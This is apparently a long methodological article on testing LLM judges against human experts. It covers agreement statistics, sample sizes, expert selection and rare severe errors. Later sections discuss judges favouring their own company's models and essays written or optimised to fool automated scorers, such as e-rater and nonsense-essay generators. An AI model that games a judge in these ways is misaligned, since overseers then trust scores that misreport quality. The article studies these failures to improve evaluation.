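| Criterion | Rank correlation: jury (300 diagnoses) | Rank correlation: re-score panel (30) | QWK: jury (300) | QWK: re-score panel (30) |
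|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Alternative diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury is ahead in every row, by a wide margin on rank correlation and a narrow one on QWK, but the sample sizes are very different. With 30 diagnoses, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.40 runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.67. Rouillard and colleagues acknowledge that not all the differences are statistically significant. It would have been fairer to compare the jury and the re-score panel on the same 30 diagnoses.

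The doctors' correlations may also be too low to serve as a good baseline. If the two sets of specialists were equally reliable, a judge that always gave the expert true score would correlate with the primary panels at about √0.40 = 0.63 on the diagnosis. The jury exceeded this limit, reaching 0.68, and did so on alternative diagnoses and clinical reasoning as well. The 30 diagnoses may understate how well doctors agree, and the re-score panel may have been less accurate than the primary panels because it did not see the patients' records.

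The QWK results are closer because the jury was too strict. Bassett and colleagues put the difference at about one point on the 5-point scale, although the average scores in the companion paper (3.0 to 3.7 for the specialists, 2.5 to 3.3 for the models) suggest somewhat less. Individual jury models matched the primary panels' exact score on 20% to 32% of diagnoses, compared with 30% to 37% for the re-score panel. The jury had the best rank correlation of any evaluator, but o3 alone had the best QWK. Averaging o3 with two stricter judges improved the ordering but made the scores less accurate.

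Bassett and colleagues corrected the judges' strictness with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from each judge's scores on each criterion to the specialists' scores. The curve can never fall as the judge's score rises. The correction removed the average gap but also narrowed the spread of scores. Before it, the hospital's own ward diagnoses, in the cases where the models had disagreed with them most, had the lowest average score, 29% below the best model's. Afterward the difference was 13%. Bassett and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the ceiling at 5. The regression probably contributes too, because it replaces each judge score with an average of the specialists' scores.

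This compression matters most for dangerous diagnoses. On the jury's raw scores, 65 of the 300 ward diagnoses fell below 2, the cut-off for severe risk. After calibration, only five fell below a new cut-off of 2.5. Bassett and colleagues describe this cut-off as stricter, equivalent to roughly 1.5 on the raw scale, so compression does not account for the whole drop. Still, calibration that improves agreement on average can leave very few scores at the low end of the scale, where doctors would look for danger.

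### Fourteen models and twelve crop scientists

A larger panel erred in the opposite direction. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice for rice farmers from an analysis of 28 Japanese fields and then revised it ten times. Twelve crop scientists and 14 LLM judges from five companies scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, without knowing the order in which Claude had written them.

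The panel's average was higher than the crop scientists' on every criterion, by 1.42 to 2.27 points. The panel agreed with them much more closely on the order of the versions, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.90. Each correlation is based on only 11 pairs of averages, and two of the eight (one for each of the seven criteria and one for their mean) have confidence intervals that include zero.

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can help decide when to stop revising, since a constant shift in scores doesn't change which version is best. The panel's scores peaked within one version of the crop scientists' on all eight series, but the shift was not constant.

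| Version | Crop scientists | LLM panel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.68 | 4.78 | 1.10 |
| Highest-scoring (third revision for the scientists, fourth for the panel) | 4.91 | 6.21 | 1.30 |
| Tenth revision | 2.64 | 5.18 | 2.54 |

The crop scientists thought the tenth revision was worse than the original, and the LLM panel thought it was better. Subtracting the panel's average excess of 1.80 points from its scores would leave them 0.70 too low for the original and 0.74 too high for the tenth revision. The crop scientists' score for conciseness also fell from a high of 4.83 to 2.33 as the advice grew longer, while the models' score fell only from 5.93 to 5.14.

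Individual judges varied widely. Gemini 3.0 Pro came within one version of the crop scientists' favourite on seven of the eight series, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so on one. The panel's average did better than either, so combining the judges helped here, but the average hides how poorly some of them did. Singling out Gemini as a reliable judge would be riskier, because the best of 14 judges on 11 versions may have come out ahead partly by luck.

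### Running the same judge again

Some evaluators build a panel from one model by running it several times. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different scores. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each on MT-Bench and on SummaC, where the judge labels a summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source. The accuracy figures below are for SummaC and give equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing would score 50%.

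| Judge | Alpha across runs, SummaC | Alpha across runs, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

On MT-Bench, even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items. These judges are older than the current commercial models, which may be more consistent. Bassett and colleagues repeated their jury's scoring 30 times and found a standard deviation of about 10% of the average diagnosis score, but they tested only three diagnoses. Some repeated runs split evenly between 3 and 4, which adjacent agreement would count as agreement.

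A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. The gain is small because the runs share the same training and interpretation of the prompt. Voting can correct a mistake made in one of the three runs, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

Turning off the randomness makes a judge give the same answer each time. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this hurts performance, but the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the normal variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude only that it didn't improve accuracy.

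### Models that grade their own family's work

Panel members may also favour work by models from their own company. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compares models' work with that of professionals on tasks such as writing legal documents and financial forecasts. Experts took 109 minutes on average to review a piece of work, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. This grader is a single model, but it shows how a panel member from the same family might grade.

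The expert and the grader each choose the model's work (1), the professional's work (0) or a tie (0.5). Agreement is 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores, so a tie against a win scores 0.5. Agreement was 65.7% between the grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for the experts.

These averages depend partly on how good the assessed model is. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's 12.5% of the time, and GPT-5's 39%. Ignoring ties, a grader that always chose the professional's work would agree with the experts on 87.5% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 61% for GPT-5. Agreement in the paper is highest for the least capable models, as these figures would lead us to expect.

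The grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, and the paper links this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. The grader's agreement with experts was closer to the experts' agreement with each other when the work came from other companies' models, which supports the suspicion of favouritism. But agreement falls whether a grader rates the work of related models too generously or too harshly. An evaluator who wants to establish favouritism has to check whether the grader chooses OpenAI's work more often than the experts do.

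The two panels give mixed evidence on whether models favour their own work. In the rice study, Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, was the worst judge at identifying the experts' favourite version. Yamaguchi and colleagues liken this to self-preference. However, Claude wrote all 11 versions, so a general preference for its own work would have raised every score without changing which version scored highest. In the hospital study, no jury member scored its own company's diagnoses more favourably. The jury had a reference diagnosis to compare with, which may have made its judgements less dependent on taste than a choice between two finished documents would be.

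Even a judge's modest preference for its own company's models could change a close ranking. GPT-5.1 led the hospital comparison by 0.03 to 0.12 points, depending on the criterion. If one of the three judges had added 0.3 points to its own company's models, their panel averages would have risen by 0.1. But the Anthropic and Google judges also ranked GPT-5.1 first overall, which rules out such a preference as the reason for its lead. Readers could not check this from the panel average alone.

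### What agreement among the judges can prove

Models on a panel can agree closely and still score inaccurately, though researchers sometimes treat close agreement as a sign that the scores are sound. In the hospital study, the three models agreed with one another more than they agreed with the specialists, and more than the two sets of specialists agreed with each other. Yet all three models were too strict. They agreed partly because they shared a standard that the specialists did not hold, which no calculation on the models' scores alone could have revealed.

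Disagreement within a panel is more informative than agreement, since at least one model must be wrong if the item has a single correct score. An evaluator can use disagreement to choose items for expert review. Agreement would be equally useful only if the models' errors were independent. If they were, the three jury models, at their individual error rates, would all have missed the same dangerous diagnosis in about one of every 8,000 such cases. The published counts imply that all three did so in two of the 95 cases.

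## Too few items, too few experts and rare scores

The estimate that the hospital jury's models shared their errors was based on eight diagnoses, and the Thai examiners' agreement was based on 15 answers. Agreement figures from so few items are imprecise. More items would make them more precise but wouldn't make two or three experts representative of their profession. Even a fairly large random sample may contain almost none of the rare answers that matter most.

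### What ten or fifty items can show

If a judge comes within one point of an expert on 9 of 10 essays, its adjacent agreement is 90% in that sample, but its rate over all similar essays could be quite different. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the sample reasonably well, which here is about 56% to 99.7%. Those are the limits because a judge with the lower rate would agree on 9 or more essays in only 2.5% of samples, and a judge with the upper rate would agree on 9 or fewer in only 2.5%.

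| Items | Within one point | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 56% to 99.7% |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% |

Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many items. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, which is often untrue when one student supplies several.

Both problems affect a trial of typed exams in *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026). One language model interviews the student while a second, hidden from the student, grades the answers during the conversation. In a course with 11 students, the hidden model graded 40 attempts on a four-step scale: Excellent, Satisfactory, Needs Improvement and Unsatisfactory. After the course, Claude Fable 5, a model from a different company, graded the finished transcripts. It gave the same grade as the hidden model on 35% of attempts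 and came within one grade on 80%.

These percentages measure agreement between two language models, so they don't show how well either agrees with an expert. The original grader gave 20 Excellents, 10 Satisfactories and five of each lower grade, so a judge that always answered "Satisfactory" would have been within one grade on 35 of the 40 attempts, or 87.5%, which is higher than the observed 80%. The 95% interval for that 80% runs from about 64% to 91%, but it is too narrow because students could repeat the assignments and the 40 attempts came from at most 11 people.

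Claude gave only two Excellents. To find out why, Challen and Zilles had GPT-5.2, the model behind the original grader, grade the finished transcripts as well. It matched Claude on 65% of attempts and came within one grade on 39 of 40, but matched its own original grades only about a third of the time. The main cause was therefore the grading method, not the model. The original grader, which worked turn by turn, seems to have given students too much credit for points the interviewer had drawn out of them.

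The only human grades came from the two authors, Challen and Zilles, who independently graded ten of the transcripts without seeing the models' grades. They gave the same grade on six and were within one grade on nine. On the same ten, the two models that had graded finished transcripts gave the same grade on seven and were within one grade on nine. Challen and Zilles conclude that the models were about as consistent with each other as they were, but with only ten transcripts, the true rate of agreement within one grade could be 60% for either pair, rather than the observed 90%. They had also chosen the sample to include more disagreements than usual, so they would probably have agreed more often on ten random transcripts.

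### "No significant difference" and non-inferiority

Evaluators sometimes test whether a judge agrees with experts significantly less often than the experts agree with each other. Even a poor judge can pass this test if the sample is small. Suppose two experts are within one point of each other on nine of ten essays, and the judge is within one point of an expert on only five essays, all among those nine. The experts then did better on four essays and the judge on none. If the judge were as good as an expert, each of those four essays would be equally likely to favour either side, and all four would favour the same side 2 × 1/16 = 12.5% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the evaluator would report no significant difference between 90% and 50% agreement.

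Such a result does not rule out equal agreement, but it does not rule out a large difference either. To show that a judge is nearly as good as an expert, an evaluator can use a non-inferiority test. The evaluator chooses a margin, $\delta$, the largest acceptable loss of agreement. The judge passes only if the data rule out a loss as large as $\delta$.

Let $b$ be the share of items on which only the judge and the expert are within one point, and $c$ the share on which only the two experts are. Items on which both pairs agree, or neither does, cancel out. The difference in agreement and its standard error are

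$$d = b - c, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}},$$

and the judge passes if $d - 1.96\,\text{SE}$ is above $-\delta$.

Suppose each pair agrees on 45 of 50 essays. On three essays only the judge and the expert agree, and on three others only the two experts agree. The difference in agreement is zero and its standard error is 4.9 percentage points, so the lower limit is −9.6 points. With a margin of five points, the judge fails even though its observed agreement equals the experts'. With 200 essays and the same proportions, the lower limit is −4.8 points and the judge just passes.

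A judge that really was as good as the experts would pass only about half the time with 200 essays, because its agreement in a particular sample could easily fall a little below theirs. For an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(b + c)}{\delta^2},$$

which is about 380 essays in this example. These formulas are approximate and work poorly when only a few items favour either side. If the evaluator compares the judge with both experts and averages the results, resampling the essays many times gives a suitable interval.

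The margin should depend on the consequences of errors. If the judge will grade 10,000 answers, a margin of five percentage points allows up to 500 more answers with an error of two points or more. The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find one that the judge meets. The tolerance ε in the alt-test works in a similar way. The 0.10 limit on the loss of QWK is also a margin, but it usually applies only to the estimate and not to the interval around it, so a judge can meet it by luck on a small sample.

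### How well three experts represent their field

The exam study also had only two human graders, and another pair of teachers might agree more or less often. Adding more transcripts would not have solved this problem. One of the two graders was an author who had developed the system and its rubrics, and who graded more strictly than the other. They were two grades apart on one transcript, partly because one averaged the grades for its parts and the other went by the weakest part.

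A larger test with three experts shows how much the choice of experts can matter. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured how much 12 commercial language models would help someone misuse chemistry or biology. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave two kinds of score from 0 to 100. The defence score measures how well a model resists five rounds of increasing pressure to give dangerous help. The harm score measures how useful an answer would be to someone trying to cause harm.

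Three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 of the conversations for defence and 50 answers for harm. The experts did not know which model had produced each one or how the judge had scored it.

| | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation among the experts | 0.912 | 0.853 |
| Rank correlation, judge and experts' mean | 0.777 | 0.627 |
| 95% interval for the rank correlation | 0.62 to 0.88 | 0.38 to 0.79 |
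| Intraclass correlation, judge and experts' mean | 0.508 | 0.506 |
| Each expert's average score | 62.9, 62.1, 51.2 | 46.1, 43.7, 36.3 |
| Judge's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Judge's average minus the experts' | +23.8 | +18.4 |

The judge ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts but scored them much too high. Its defence scores made the models look safer than the experts thought they were, and its harm scores made the answers look more dangerous. Individual gaps between the judge's and experts' scores varied widely, with 95% expected to fall between −28 and 75 points on defence and between −14 and 50 on harm.

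The judge's offset also depends on which experts took part. One of the three consistently gave lower scores than the others. On defence, the judge scored 19.6 points above the highest-scoring expert and 31.3 points above the lowest-scoring one.

If the three experts are a random sample from a large group of specialists whose average scores follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the whole group's average on these 50 conversations is 58.7 ± 16.2. The judge's true offset could then be anywhere from about 8 to 40 points. The judge very likely scores too high, but how much too high is unclear. Having the same three experts score 5,000 conversations would hardly narrow this range, because its width comes almost entirely from differences between experts. Jin and colleagues calculated their intervals for the rank correlations by resampling the items but not the experts, so those intervals leave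 out this uncertainty.

If experts' average severity has a standard deviation of $s$, the mean of $K$ experts typically differs from their profession's average by $s/\sqrt{K}$, however many items they score. An evaluator can reduce this error without paying for more scores by spreading them across more experts. Two experts who both score the same 300 essays produce 600 scores, and six experts produce the same number if each of the 15 possible pairs scores a different set of 20 essays. Using six experts reduces the error from severity by about 42%, and the expert baseline becomes the average agreement of 15 pairs instead of the agreement of one pair.

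### Dividing a budget between items and raters

Evaluators also have to decide how many people should score each item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology examined how best to divide a fixed budget of $N \times K$ ratings between $N$ items and $K$ raters per item. They fitted a simulator to five sets of real labels covering toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensive language and two questions about job-related tweets.

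Pandita and colleagues used simulated items to check whether a significance test could detect the better of two models. For each item, the human labels and model A's labels came from the same probabilities. Model B's labels came from those probabilities mixed with noise, so A was better by design. The simulations varied the budget from 100 to 50,000 total ratings and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough with at least one of the four metrics. The smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than 10 raters per item.

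The best split between items and raters depended on the metric. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that extra items help more for testing whether a model matches the majority label, and extra raters help more for testing whether it reproduces the range of human opinion. They say the usual one to five raters per item is often too few.

Other studies differ on whether to collect more ratings per item or to rate more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than fewer responses on more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the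 studies measured success differently and the second compared only one rating per document with two.

The *Forest vs Tree* simulations don't show that an essay examination needs more than ten experts per essay. They used unordered labels for fairly subjective questions and compared two models, whereas evaluating a grader means measuring how closely that one grader follows expert scores. For that purpose, a new essay usually adds more information than another expert score for an essay already scored. But some essays still need at least two expert scores, to calculate the expert baseline and PRMSE.

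The simulations also treated the raters of each item as new people. Real raters usually score many items and bring the same habits to all of them, and ignoring this makes a study look more conclusive than it is. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. In the toxic comments data, where the same raters had labelled batches of 20 comments, this raised the number of ratings needed to detect the better model from 500 to 2,500 when the metric was accuracy against the majority label.

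### Rare scores disappear in the average

Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers contain a severe error, and the judge scores all 20 two points too high. If it is within one point of the experts on the other 980, its adjacent agreement is 98%. A judge that also scored the 20 severe answers correctly would reach 100%, only two percentage points more. A random validation set of 50 answers would contain one severe answer on average, but 36% of such sets would contain none, and on those sets both judges would have 100% adjacent agreement.

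Reporting agreement separately for each expert score would reveal the problem, since the first judge's agreement on severe answers is 0%. But this works only if the validation set contains enough severe answers. If a judge is right on all four severe answers in a sample, the 95% interval for its success rate on them starts at 40%, compared with 83% if it is right on 20 out of 20.

The *FUSE* results show how much a judge's error can change with severity. Jin and colleagues grouped the items by the experts' majority verdict and calculated the median gap between the judge's score and the experts' mean score in each group.

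| Experts' verdict | Median gap, defence | Median gap, harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

On defence, the judge's scores were close to the experts' when a model had behaved safely but 46 points too high when it had not. The average offset of 23.8 therefore understates the errors that matter most. On harm, the judge's scores were close to the experts' for the most dangerous answers but much too high for the safe ones.

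On both scales, the judge overshoots most where the experts' scores are lowest, as a judge that rarely gives low scores would. Jin and colleagues describe these overshoots as failures in opposite directions, but the scales also run in opposite directions, since a dangerous item gets a low defence score and a high harm score. The groups are small, so the exact medians are uncertain.

Because of the offsets, Jin and colleagues use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. But an offset that varies can also distort rankings, as with the rice advice. Suppose the experts give half of model X's conversations a defence score of 95 and the other half 25, averaging 60, and give all of model Y's conversations 55. Adding the median gap for each type of conversation (safe, unsafe and borderline) turns X's scores into 98.5 and 71, averaging 84.75, and Y's into 88.2. The judge still orders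 the individual conversations correctly but ranks Y above X.

Five other language models, acting as judges, ranked the 12 models' defences almost exactly as GPT-4o-mini did (rank correlation 0.988). This agreement doesn't rule out such a distortion, because the other judges may also be reluctant to give low scores. The experts scored only 50 conversations across the 12 models, which is too few to check the ranking.

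### QWK and AC2 when some scores are rare

QWK responds more strongly than adjacent agreement to errors on extreme scores, but in small samples it can depend heavily on one or two items. In the ten-essay example from the first section, expert A and the judge had a QWK of 0.61. Without essay 7, which the expert scored 1 and the judge scored 3, QWK rises to 0.68. Without essay 10, which the expert scored 6 and the judge scored 5, it falls to 0.44. It falls even though the judge was one point off on essay 10, because removing the only 6 narrows the spread of the scores.

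Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, used a public set of essays and synthetic data to examine how dataset size, score balance and scale length affect quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). They found situations in which QWK was unstable or misleading. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) raises similar concerns and adds that squaring the size of an error may not reflect how serious the error is under the rubric.

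Albatarni and Elsayed recommend other measures as more reliable, particularly variants of Gwet's AC2. Like kappa, AC2 corrects agreement for chance, but it estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, the estimate is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average of the two raters' rates for one category. This is close to zero when almost all items fall into the other category, so AC2 avoids the very low values that kappa can give when raters agree on nearly everything.

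The same property makes AC2 poor at detecting missed rare cases. Suppose experts label 20 of 1,000 answers severe. One judge labels none severe, and another correctly labels 10 of the 20 severe but also wrongly labels 10 other answers severe.

| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC2 | Severe answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels none severe | 98% | 0 | 0.98 | 0 of 20 |
| Finds half, with 10 false alarms | 98% | 0.49 | 0.98 | 10 of 20 |

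AC2 is the same for both judges to two decimal places. Kappa differs, but it depends on a few answers and would vary a lot between samples. An evaluator who cares about severe answers should therefore report how many of them the judge found, alongside whichever overall statistic they use.

### Oversampling and reweighting

When severe answers make up 2% of the total, experts have to score about 1,000 random answers to find 20 of them. Oversampling reduces the number they have to score. The evaluator flags answers that are likely to be severe, using an imperfect screen such as an earlier mark, a keyword search or another model's score, then has experts score a larger share of the flagged answers than of the rest. The judge's own scores are a poor screen because the severe answers it misses would end up in the unflagged group, where experts score few answers.

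Suppose a screen flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers. The experts score one in five of the flagged answers and one in 30 of the others.

| Group | Answers | Scored by experts | Judge within one point | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 140 | 5 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 300 | 291 | 30 |

The judge is within one point on 431 of the 500 scored answers, or 86.2%. This underestimates agreement across the whole set, because agreement is lower on flagged answers, which make up 40% of the sample but only 10% of all answers. To correct for this, the evaluator weights each answer by the number of answers it represents, which is 5 for flagged answers and 30 for the rest. The estimate becomes (140 × 5 + 291 × 30)/10,000 = 94.3%.

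QWK needs the same weights, because oversampling high or low scores would otherwise inflate it. The ten exam transcripts that the two authors graded would also need weights before their 90% agreement could be used to estimate agreement on all 40 attempts.

Now suppose the experts find 60 severe answers in the flagged group and one in the other group. A random sample of 500 would have contained only about 17. Suppose also that the judge is within one point of the experts on 24 of the 60, but not on the one from the other group. After weighting, the 61 answers represent 60 × 5 + 1 × 30 = 330 severe answers, so the judge's adjacent agreement on severe answers is 24 × 5/330, or about 36%, compared with 94.3% overall.

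This estimate is weak because it relies on a single severe answer that the screen missed to represent 30 of the 330. If the experts had found three such answers and the judge had missed them all, the estimated number of severe answers would have risen to 390 and the judge's agreement with the experts on severe answers would have fallen to 31%. When a screen misses many severe answers, the evaluator needs experts to score more of the unflagged answers.

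## Answers written or trained to please the judge

All of these estimates assume that the judge will keep grading the kind of answers that experts scored in the validation set. That may change once people can gain from a high score. ETS tested this on e-rater, the early essay-scoring program. ETS had reported that e-rater and human readers agreed on more than 97% of GMAT essays, almost certainly counting one-point gaps as agreement.

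For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing experts who knew how the e-rater program worked to write essays that it would score wrongly. Human readers scored the same essays, so the gap between the human and e-rater scores showed how well each attempt had worked. The writers were better at getting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater could fail if a high-stakes test used it as the only scorer. The GMAT had some protection because it paired e-rater with a human rater.

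Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later built a program that writes nonsense essays. He recounts in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that several scoring engines gave such essays high scores. ETS responded with a check that flags essays from his program, and Powers and colleagues (2014) say that later versions of e-rater also flag essays like those in the 2001 challenge. Such checks address known weaknesses but provide little evidence about whether an engine has others.

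A scoring engine can agree closely with human raters on ordinary essays and still give high scores to nonsense. Scoring engines measure features that usually accompany good writing, and a writer who aims only for those features can produce them without writing well. Advocates of automated scoring first defended it by how closely it reproduced human scores, but Perelman argues in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that this proved insufficient.

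### How selection finds the judge's mistakes

A judge's mistakes can become common even if nobody tries to mislead it. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 6 and gets 98 of every 100 right, but gives the other two a 6 when they deserve a 3. A system writes $N$ answers to each question and returns the one with the highest score.

If none of the system's answers deserves a 6, the system picks an overrated answer whenever there is one among the $N$, which happens with probability $1 - 0.98^N$. If 5% of answers deserve a 6, they tie with the overrated ones, and the system picks one of the tied answers at random.

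| Answers to choose from | Overrated answer returned, none deserves a 6 | Overrated answer returned, 5% deserve a 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% |
| 50 | 64% | 28% |
| 100 | 87% | 29% |

When the system has 100 answers to choose from and none deserves a 6, the same judge has 98% adjacent agreement with an accurate expert on all the answers the system writes, but 13% on those it returns. A prize committee that read only the judge's top-scoring entries would have the same problem, even if no entrant knew about the judge. The problem is smaller when excellent answers are common, but the judge and the expert still differ by more than one point on 29% of returned answers, compared with 2% of all answers.

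Selection also magnifies random error. Suppose a judge's score is the true score plus an independent error, both normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The average error $e$ among answers that receive the score $j$ is

$$E[e \mid j] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(j - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the judge's mean score, assuming it is unbiased overall. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors 0.5, an answer three points above the mean is overrated by 0.6 points on average.

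Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested how well a judge picked the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave equal scores in 67% of comparisons. When the judge compared two answers directly instead of scoring them separately, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement in a best-of-two test. An evaluator who plans to use a judge to select answers therefore needs to test how well it selects them.

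### Answers written by models

A change of author can also lower agreement without any selection. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on written answers to 15 German law problems. For each problem, the researchers took one answer from a person working alone, one from a person with AI assistance and one from a language model. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each answer out of 100 without knowing who had written it. The person who had set the problem also graded each answer.

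The alt-test compared the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with five reviewers, using the problem-setter's grades as the standard. On the 30 answers written by people, with or without AI assistance, the judge was a statistically acceptable substitute for three of the reviewers, so ω was 0.60 and it passed. On the 15 model-written answers, it was an acceptable substitute for none of the reviewers, so ω was 0.00.

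The fall from 0.60 to 0.00 exaggerates the change, because each win has to be statistically significant, which is harder with half as many answers. The judge came at least as close to the problem-setter as a reviewer did on 55% of comparisons for human-written answers and 47% for model-written ones. The drop was larger, from 62% to 41%, with the other reviewers as the standard. The judge's average error also rose, from 10.8 to 13.1 points.

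Noisier reviewers don't explain the drop. A single reviewer's reliability was 0.69 on model-written answers and 0.71 on answers by people working alone. It was only 0.46 on AI-assisted answers, and this low reliability probably made the human-written set easier for the judge to pass.

Five of the six judges, all except GPT-5.4-mini, scored the models' answers more generously. The table gives each judge's average score minus the reviewers' average.

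| Judge | Human-written answers | Model-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +8.7 | +16.7 |

The smaller shifts could be chance, since there were only 15 model-written answers, but Gemini's shift is about three times its standard error. Offsets of this size affect which answers pass. Qwen passed 88% of the answers that 12 language models wrote to these problems, and subtracting its measured offset reduces that to 58%. Nobody had optimised the answers for any of the judges, and doing so could widen the gap.

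A model judge can also miss errors that experts consider fatal. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade written legal answers, describes a Polish study by Karp and colleagues in which a model judge scored three model-written court judgments. The judge had the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three. Three judgments are too few to establish how often this happens, but the gap is too large to attribute to borderline cases.

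*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that judges comparing two versions of a research paper section chose the one by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 over the human expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the set-up. Rubrics tuned on high-quality human-written sections reversed this preference on new papers. However, the comparison assumes that the published human version is better, and a rubric tuned to favour human writing might reward human style as well as quality.

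### What a rubric rewards

Sometimes the rubric favours essays by language models. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the scores that three Korean language and literature students gave to 30 essays, using 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. No LLM judge took part. The 24 essays by language models averaged 71.79 points, and the six by school students averaged 53.44.

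Two formal criteria, spelling norms and a suitable register, accounted for 44.7% of the difference. Model essays received the maximum score in all 72 ratings for spelling and in 70 of 72 for register. The school students averaged highest on natural Korean phrasing and creativity of content, where the three readers agreed poorly. The rubric gave half its points to expression, while the national framework the readers had consulted gave it 10 out of 45.

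A judge that applied this rubric exactly as the readers did would also give the model essays much higher totals. Developers who trained a model to raise the total could gain little more from spelling or register, and the training signal for creativity would depend on whose taste the judge shared. The study is small, and the readers had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models. They also guessed the source of each essay while scoring it, which may have influenced their scores.

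### Harmless changes and deliberate attacks

A judge should give an answer the same score after a change that does not affect its quality. RAND, an American research institute, tested this with the tools described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). Four judges scored about ten school essays per test on a scale from 1 to 6. One test changed the essays' layout but not their wording. The table gives the average distance from the expected score, in points.

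| Judge | Exact copies | After one layout change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Claude's average error of 1.7 means at least two of its ten scores were more than one point off, so its adjacent agreement was at most 80%. Claude was also 0.9 points off on exact copies, so the layout did not cause all of that error. Two other layout changes produced errors of only 0.4 to 0.8 points, mostly smaller than the errors on exact copies. A change of layout is unlikely to make a judge more accurate, so these smaller errors show how uncertain results from ten essays are.

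Dev and colleagues found no judge that was reliable on all four of their benchmarks. On one set of yes-or-no safety judgements, they had a model rewrite responses to reverse the correct verdict, and the judges gave the new verdict only 50% of the time on average. The judges are older models, and newer ones may do better. But none of the essays came from someone trying to raise their score, so the tests may also understate how much a determined writer could raise it.

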